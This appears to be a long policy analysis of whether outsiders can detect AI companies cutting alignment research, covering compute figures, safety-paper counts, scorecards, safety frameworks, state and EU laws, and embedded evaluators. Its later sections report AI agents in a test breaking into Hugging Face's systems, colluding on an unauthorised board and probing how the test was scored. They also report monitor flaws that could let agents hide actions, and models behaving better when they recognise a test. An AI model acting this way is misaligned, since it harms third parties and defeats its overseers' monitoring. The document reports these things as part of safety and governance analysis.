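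Anthropic has come closest to publishing such a figure. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* describes a September 2026 blog post in which the company said safety work used 6% of its computing power for AI R&D and 12% of its computing power for AI-driven R&D. The figures cover one sample week in July. The denominator is clear but excludes the chips that serve customers, so the 6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%.

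One week is a weak basis for judging a programme. A large training run that week will lower safety's share and a large safety experiment will raise it, even if policy hasn't changed. Safety also covers more than alignment research, whose share may be smaller. But if Anthropic repeated the measurement every quarter with the same definitions, outsiders could see a trend, which is more useful for detecting a cut than a precise level.

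### Safety papers

Publications are the only indicator that has been counted over several years for every large developer. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a tracking project called AI Lab Watch, listed the companies' technical safety papers up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended his list to the end of May 2026 and added companies he had not covered. The list includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, such as interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) and tests for dangerous capabilities. It excludes model cards and papers on hallucinations.

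| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company's count of safety papers can rise during the cuts that outsiders most want to detect. OpenAI's count rose from 2 to 12 in 2024, the year it disbanded its Superalignment team. Some of those papers presumably reported work done before the team closed, and other teams at OpenAI kept publishing.

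Paper counts also don't measure the size of the work. A paper that took two people a month adds as much to the total as one that took twenty people a year. The last two columns are harder to compare with the earlier ones because a different person took over compiling the counts in mid-2025, and two people applying the same rule will include different papers.

Outsiders can try to adjust for scale by dividing the number of safety papers by the total number of papers. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, did this with 59 research posts from OpenAI's website, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He had a language model, Gemini, judge from each title whether the work was about safety. He estimated that the safety share was rising over time at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

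That seems to contradict the table, in which Anthropic's yearly count nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. Both can be right, since a company can publish more safety work while publishing even more about its products. But a reader of Finke's post pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety work appears, and gave more than a dozen examples. Another noted that the denominator is unreliable too, because companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models, while Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science unrelated to language models. Finke himself rightly called the link between his measure and what he wanted to know dubious.

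A company can also change its publication count by changing what it publishes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had sped up its sharing of unfinished safety work, partly through an alignment blog launched in December 2025. This helps other researchers, but more posts don't necessarily mean more research. Finke had heard from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that getting permission to publish had become harder, so a falling count there could reflect stricter approval rather than a cut in research.

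Outsiders also can't detect a change in a team's research questions by counting its researchers and papers. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and would pursue more practical ones. The team gave scientific reasons, and it may well be right. But if a company narrowed a team's mandate to suit its products, outsiders would likewise see as many researchers and papers as before. They could examine DeepMind's change only because the researchers explained it publicly.

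### Job advertisements and grants

Anyone can save copies of job advertisements each month for free. They show whom a company says it wants to hire. OpenAI ended its Superalignment announcement by inviting applications from research engineers, scientists and managers, who could not have known that the team would struggle to get chips. One advertisement may lead to five hires or to none, so the number of open posts is a poor guide to team size.

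The wording of job advertisements may be more useful. If a company's advertisements for alignment researchers stop mentioning long-term problems and start asking for experience with product launches, this could be an early sign that its priorities are shifting. It would be weak evidence, since managers often copy old advertisements and many researchers change teams without responding to an advertisement.

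Outsiders can measure grants when companies announce the amounts. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. Anthropic runs a fellowship that provides funding and four months of mentoring. Both companies also offer outside researchers credits for using their models, typically up to $1,000. The Future of Life Institute also lists a Google DeepMind fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, though its link leads to a third-party website, not the company's. The institute found no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta or xAI.

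Grants have the advantage of supporting researchers whom the company can't reassign to a product, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about what happens inside the company. If a researcher costs $1 million a year in salary and computing power, a company that cuts 20 alignment posts saves $20 million a year. It can then give $7.5 million of that to universities, receive praise for it and still be $12.5 million better off.

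Donations by a related body can make a company's alignment resources even harder to measure. In its survey answer on its plans for controlling advanced AI, OpenAI mentions that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, has initially committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on "AI resilience". The foundation expects to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. Some of this money will pay for foundational safety research, but these sums don't show how many chips OpenAI's own alignment researchers can use.

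### What a stock-market listing would add

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, and Anthropic took a step towards doing so in June 2026, when it confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Reuters reviewed the draft, and The Indian Express noted in its summary that Anthropic had not disclosed what it spends on safety research. The company told investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on it are unclear, but it did not tell them how it divides those resources.

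The company filed publicly on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. If Anthropic had used all of that for R&D, and if the July week was typical, safety's 6% share would have cost about $540 million in six months. This is a rough ceiling, and the true figure must be lower because the $8.95 billion also covers the chips that serve customers.

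According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the filing also reports a total of about 5,300 employees at the end of September. That gives outsiders a reliable total for calculating the share of employees who are safety researchers, but they would still have to estimate the number of safety researchers.

A stock-market listing mostly adds reliable totals, which can hide a shift from research to development, as at Lucent. The totals are least informative for large groups. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, and alignment research is a tiny part of the R&D each reports. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, listed on 12 June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Its group accounts have to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI models.

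If Anthropic published a safety budget, shareholders who thought it too large or too small would have limited power to change it, because the founders plan to keep 50.1% of the votes on key matters.

### Scorecards

The most prominent scorecard is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards rather than ranking the companies against one another. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts'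 grades for each area and then averaged the six area scores, using the American scale, on which an A is 4 points and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
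| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C since the previous edition, but its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 points that a C+ is worth. The panel also gained a member between the editions, and the institute added two indicators on current harms.

None of the 37 indicators measures a company's internal safety staff, computing power or spending. The closest are the count of safety papers and the support for outside researchers, both in the existential safety area. If every indicator in an area had equal weight, the paper count would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall grade. A company whose mark for publications fell from B to F would then lose about 0.13 points overall, less than the gap between a C+ and a C. The reviewers can give publications more weight. They can also consider staffing informally,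 and the institute advised xAI to build a substantial safety team because it had found no evidence of a meaningful one.

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify companies' claims, and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) likewise reported that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey, the first time xAI had not done so since the first edition.

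A company with a poor grade could fairly object that it loses marks for saying little, whatever it does in private. It could also object to being graded on whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company may reject such a ban and still run a good alignment programme. But these two indicators have little effect on the overall grade, and the complaint about silence is weak on staff numbers, because any of the nine companies could report them by filling in one line of the survey.

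Other scorecards are no better at measuring resources. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measured how much developers disclosed about their models in 2023 and 2024. AI Lab Watch examined the companies' safety practices more broadly, but Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025. The count of safety papers continued only because another organisation took it over.

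## Published safety frameworks and the laws that require them

If companies committed in writing to a certain amount of alignment research, outsiders would have less to estimate and could hold each company to its own figure, as they tried to do with OpenAI's 20%. A company's safety framework is the natural place for such a commitment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with one, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

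### From a threshold to a published report

In most frameworks, the company first describes a dangerous capability, then tests its models for it, applies stronger safeguards to any model that has it, decides whether to go ahead, and publishes its reasoning.

OpenAI went through most of these steps with a model called Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

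OpenAI acted before it had a final result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the safeguards, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet them. It also promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

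Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage. A model reaches the fourth, automated R&D, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grew threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9×, doubling the pace would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81× in one year. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026 and admits that it is hard to apply.

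Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff draft a Risk Report on the company's models and safeguards. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that competitors create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic then publishes it with some passages removed. An outside review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated R&D threshold and the removed passages matter to the overall judgement.

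Anthropic reportedly activated part of the policy in November 2026, shortly before its planned stock-market listing. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, adds that the Future of Life Institute criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April 2026 version better than its predecessor, partly because of a stricter security standard. But it found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

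### Whether a company could halve its alignment research

Anthropic could halve its alignment research without breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy contains no figure for safety staff, computing power or alignment research. At most, it requires the responsible scaling officer, an Anthropic employee, to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" for carrying out the policy. This clause doesn't cover work that the policy doesn't require.

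An early version of Anthropic's framework mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this and other specifics with more general requirements, explaining that fixed methods can go out of date. The 1% figure applied only to testing, so it would not have protected long-term research.

Anthropic's policy requires alignment evaluations of the models that each Risk Report covers, which protects the researchers who do those evaluations. If these researchers make up no more than half of the alignment staff, Anthropic could take the whole cut from the rest and still publish every report on time.

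A cut to long-term research could still weaken the reports after some years. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August builds its case on misalignment from eight claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. None of the eight is about staff or computing power, but the evidence for them comes partly from research. If models become more capable and methods of examining them don't keep up, Anthropic will find the same claims harder to defend. A good outside reviewer might notice the weaker argument, but would find it much harder to trace the weakness to a staffing decision made three years earlier.

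The same is very likely true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks also cover what models can do and how to contain them, not research budgets. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's 2025 text as clearly better than the previous version but inadequate on misalignment. It criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. If the required confidence is unclear, it is also unclear how much research is needed to reach it.

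OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI also announced it was giving more computing power to the study of how its systems reason and act. OpenAI did not say how much more, so if it later reversed the increase, nobody outside the company could show that it had done so.

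The new rules may protect some alignment work indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. A company that enforces such rules can't release a model without people to produce the evidence, so cutting those people would delay its products. Researchers who work on problems outside these reviews don't get this protection.

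### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a company withdrawing a safety promise. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did, and it required Anthropic to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

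Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moved some of its more demanding requirements to the second list, including RAND Security Level 4, a high standard for protecting a model's weights from theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

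Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all competitors with a model past the automated R&D threshold, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have such an argument, it will match their safeguards and delay if necessary. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about other companies to tell whether either condition holds.

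In return, version 3.0 introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public targets rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress openly.

Anthropic's main reason was that one company pausing would not make the industry safe. It argued that if others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The current policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company also argued that governments had been slow to act and had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

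Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work, and he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily have read the old text as an unconditional promise to stop, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

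The critics complained mainly about trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them made later agreements harder to reach, both between companies and with governments. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. In a second post, he called the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change any part of it at any time.

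The critics are right that a reader of the 2025 text would have expected Anthropic to stop even if others didn't. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could revise the policy, but that makes the old promise weaker than Anthropic had let people believe. The argument about competitors is stronger, although it depends on a prediction about what would happen if Anthropic paused, which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing.

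The press noticed the change at once because Anthropic announced it. City AM and The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* both covered it within a day and led with the dropped promise to stop. Readers later pointed out that the definition of doubled progress could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In response, Anthropic corrected the definition on 2 April and, according to its log of changes, also made it clearer that it could still pause whenever it thought it should.

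### The alignment goal that disappeared

The roadmap had one goal for alignment, titled "Upholding Claude's Constitution". In February 2026, Anthropic committed to checking its training data against the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It would also assess the models' behaviour, partly with interpretability, and test its assessment methods on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The target date was 1 October.

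On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal without a replacement. The company reports in *Previous goals* that it did the assessments and used interpretability in them, but tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also ran the check on training data, found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, and stopped running it routinely.

Dropping a check that finds nothing new is reasonable, but Anthropic also removed its goal for testing on misaligned models after doing less of that testing than it had planned. It promises to publish more of its thinking on alignment goals later. Until then, the only specific alignment goal left on its roadmap is to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. This doesn't show that Anthropic cut any alignment research, but anyone who hoped to use the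 roadmap to detect a cut now has almost nothing to compare the company's work with.

This change was also much easier to miss than the one in February. Anthropic recorded it as the eleventh of twelve updates on the roadmap page, alongside two new policy goals. Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) took its headline from one of those goals.

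The roadmap can reveal a shift of resources, though. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for a security project from 15 May to 30 September and explained that it had put the relevant resources into other security work. Outsiders would need this kind of notice about alignment research. The notice depended on Anthropic having set a goal with a date, and alignment no longer has such a goal, apart from the one for the constitution.

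### Whether scrutiny leads companies to promise less

If a company makes a precise promise and breaks it, outsiders can prove it. In the terms used earlier, the promise brings q, the chance that outsiders read a change as a cut, close to 1. A company that has promised nothing can make the same cut and call it a reorganisation. If critics punish only the company that made the promise, executives will learn to promise less.

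The events of February 2026 partly fit this argument. Anthropic received headlines about abandoning its safety policy, which a developer with no published policy would have avoided. Anthropic's new goals are also much harder to break than its old commitment, because it can retire them. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI does so, it can argue that it has kept its word.

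Google DeepMind may have drawn a similar lesson about publicity. Its April 2026 update was the first version of its framework published without a press release. The update mostly improved the framework, so the company was probably not trying to hide a retreat. The change may have been too small to announce.

Nothing suggests that fear of criticism caused Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework. The company gave competition and slow regulation as its reasons, and Karnofsky had wanted the change long before the headlines. The expected criticism didn't stop the rewrite either. Anthropic also promised more in some respects. It committed to regular Risk Reports, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

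The argument therefore holds better for promises about conduct than for promises about disclosure. A company can lose its lead by keeping a promise to pause, while keeping a promise to publish a report takes some staff time and causes some embarrassment. A promise to spend a fixed share of computing power on alignment is a promise about conduct. OpenAI made one in 2023 and was caught breaking it, and none of the current frameworks gives competitors a reason to make another. Anthropic's figure of 6% for one week in July is a measurement, so the company can let it fall without breaking a promise.

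### How well companies have kept voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. It used a detailed rubric to grade what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

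A zero in such a study can mean that a company protects its weights but doesn't disclose how. For alignment research, the choice of commitments is a larger problem. OpenAI still had the highest score more than a year after it disbanded its Superalignment team, because the 20% pledge wasn't among the eight commitments. The companies had promised the White House that they would prioritise research on AI's risks to society, but they hadn't committed to any particular amount.

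Companies also assess themselves. Before an international summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on earlier summit commitments and said it would keep them. Anthropic's review of the first year of its policy is more useful because it lists failures. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, and left out some basic elicitation techniques. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

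Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, which is plausible for a delay of three days. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may have been the right decision, but it also made the policy easier to follow, so an outsider counting breaches would have found fewer even if Anthropic had tested exactly as before.

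Companies have since rewritten the frameworks that these scores describe. Anthropic now commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer doesn't assess results, so a smaller alignment team would pass as long as the required people signed the required reports. The legal position has changed more, since a company in California can now break the law by not following its own framework.

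### What the laws add

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's text, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, companies can sign a code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

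| Rules | What companies must publish | Must they explain changes? | Highest fine | Are resources covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Yes, within 30 days of a material change | $1m per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Yes, within 30 days | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | No |
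| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to limit risk; the full texts go to the EU's AI Office | Yes, in a changelog | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Yes, but without amounts |

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published, forbids materially false statements about whether it does, and protects employees who report certain dangers. If a company's framework promised 10% of its computing power to alignment research, lowering this to 5% would be a material change, and the company would have to publish a justification within 30 days. Using only 5% without changing the text could lead to a fine. But a company whose framework gives no figure can make the same cut without publishing a justification. Because the law makes published commitments partly enforceable, a cautious lawyer will advise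 a company to make fewer of them.

The fines in the two states are too small to change this calculation much. The cut in the earlier example saved the company $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum fine for one violation. The EU, however, could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million.

The EU code is also the only one of the three to address resources. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to giving the people who manage severe risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. This is closer to a duty to fund safety work than anything in the companies' own policies. But the company first decides what counts as "appropriate", and the AI Office can dispute that only if it knows what the company spends. The commitment also applies only to people who manage these risks, so it may not cover a team working on problems that are years away. The public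 sees at most a summary, so the code is more useful to the regulator than to reporters.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for audits from 2028. Auditors could see information that published frameworks leave out, such as who works on a safety team and which experiments were allocated chips. Whether this helps depends on the standard they use. If they only check that a company follows its own framework, and the framework doesn't mention research, the company can halve its alignment programme and still pass the audit.

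OpenAI and Anthropic both address their legal duties in documents separate from their main policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its duties in California and the EU, and it continues to use the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. The companies have a good technical reason for this, because the laws have their own definitions of catastrophic risk and of the models they cover. The separation may also limit what a regulator can enforce, if courts accept that only the legal document counts.

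Legal duties can nevertheless make a company return to a subject it has dropped. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation among the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework because the EU code requires companies to consider it. Lawmakers could similarly require companies to report how many people and how much computing power they give to alignment research.

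## Government institutes and outside evaluators working inside companies

Government institutes test models before release, and in 2026 a few non-profit evaluators began working in AI companies' offices. If these outsiders could see how many people and chips a company assigns to alignment research, the company would find it much harder to pass off a cut as a reorganisation. So far, their agreements with the companies cover models and safeguards but not resources.

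### What government institutes receive and publish

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department and began work in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Neither started with the legal power to demand access to a model. The American centre works through voluntary agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024. The British institute also depends on the companies' cooperation. A company could stop cooperating, but doing so would annoy a government that can regulate it and may be one of its customers.

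OpenAI described the practice in its survey answers, published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It said it had worked with both institutes and with independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. For its o3 model, OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints (versions saved before the model was finished) and the final candidates for launch. It includes their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

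The institutes also publish their own work. CAISI didn't need any company's permission to evaluate models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because anyone can download them. But it gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

Evaluators learn little from a test result about the research effort behind a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add to the evidence for claims about a model's safety. Suppose one company has 100 alignment researchers and another has ten, who mostly copy the first company's published methods. Their models could get the same score. If the first company then dismissed half its researchers, its next model might still do well, because the remaining staff would know the old methods. The damage would appear only when a later model needed a method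 that nobody had developed.

A bad result is also hard to interpret. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model from February 2026. The model scored nearly perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and beat the human baselines. These tests measure what the model can do, and employing more alignment researchers would not necessarily have lowered its score. Apollo declined to formally assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex.

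Institutes might learn more about staffing from what a company does after a test. If a company used to fix reported flaws within a week and now takes two months, it may have too few people working on them. The newer flaws could also be harder to fix, so an institute would need to track repair times across several models before drawing a conclusion.

The British institute also funds alignment research through the Alignment Project, to which OpenAI has contributed. The fund started in July 2025 with £15 million, or roughly $20 million. If a company researcher costs $1 million a year, as in the earlier example, this would pay for about 20 researchers for a year, compared with the 373 or so safety staff Olson counted at four companies. The money goes further at universities, where researchers cost less. But academics usually can't experiment on unreleased models and have far fewer chips, so they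 can replace only part of what a company's own team does.

The fund could still make a cut easier to excuse, because a company that has given to it can say that its money is helping alignment research grow elsewhere. No company is known to have used this excuse. The institute is also in a slightly awkward position because it tests OpenAI's models while OpenAI helps pay for its grants, although the money goes to outside researchers and not to the testers.

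### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but outside investigators reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

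The investigators were two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators acknowledged that the volume of material had forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

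They needed the help because three people working for six days have only 18 working days between them. Reading 70,000 messages and files at one a minute would take almost 1,170 hours, or about 146 eight-hour days. An investigation of whether a company had cut its alignment research might involve fewer documents, but staff lists, budgets and chip records from several years would still take weeks to understand.

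METR and Redwood were also reviewing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that summer. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

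These flaws could mean that too few people worked on the monitoring system. They could equally be normal for any new system, and OpenAI was still expanding this one during the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, published on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI removed.

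Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that evaluators should work inside companies. It points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss what a company does with a model internally before release, and whether its monitors cover every use. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. These arguments concern the safety of models, but an evaluator who works near the researchers for months could also notice if half of them left.

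### From the September pledges to contracts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded assessors in an essay on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day that his company would have them too, with "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for a company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but the same reason does not apply to news that an alignment team has lost its chips.

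On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Anthropic was the first to give details. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

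Anthropic's terms for METR are generous compared with those of the summer. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

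Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. An important difference is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank can't remove its inspectors.

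*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, shows how the redactions work in practice. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

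In this case Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which seems inconsistent with the narrow redactions it had announced three weeks earlier. The November report may have had separate terms. METR could still tell readers that most of the best evidence was missing, which it and Redwood could not have done on their own in the summer review of OpenAI.

### OpenAI's four assessors

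A month after Anthropic, OpenAI announced its agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. The company presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

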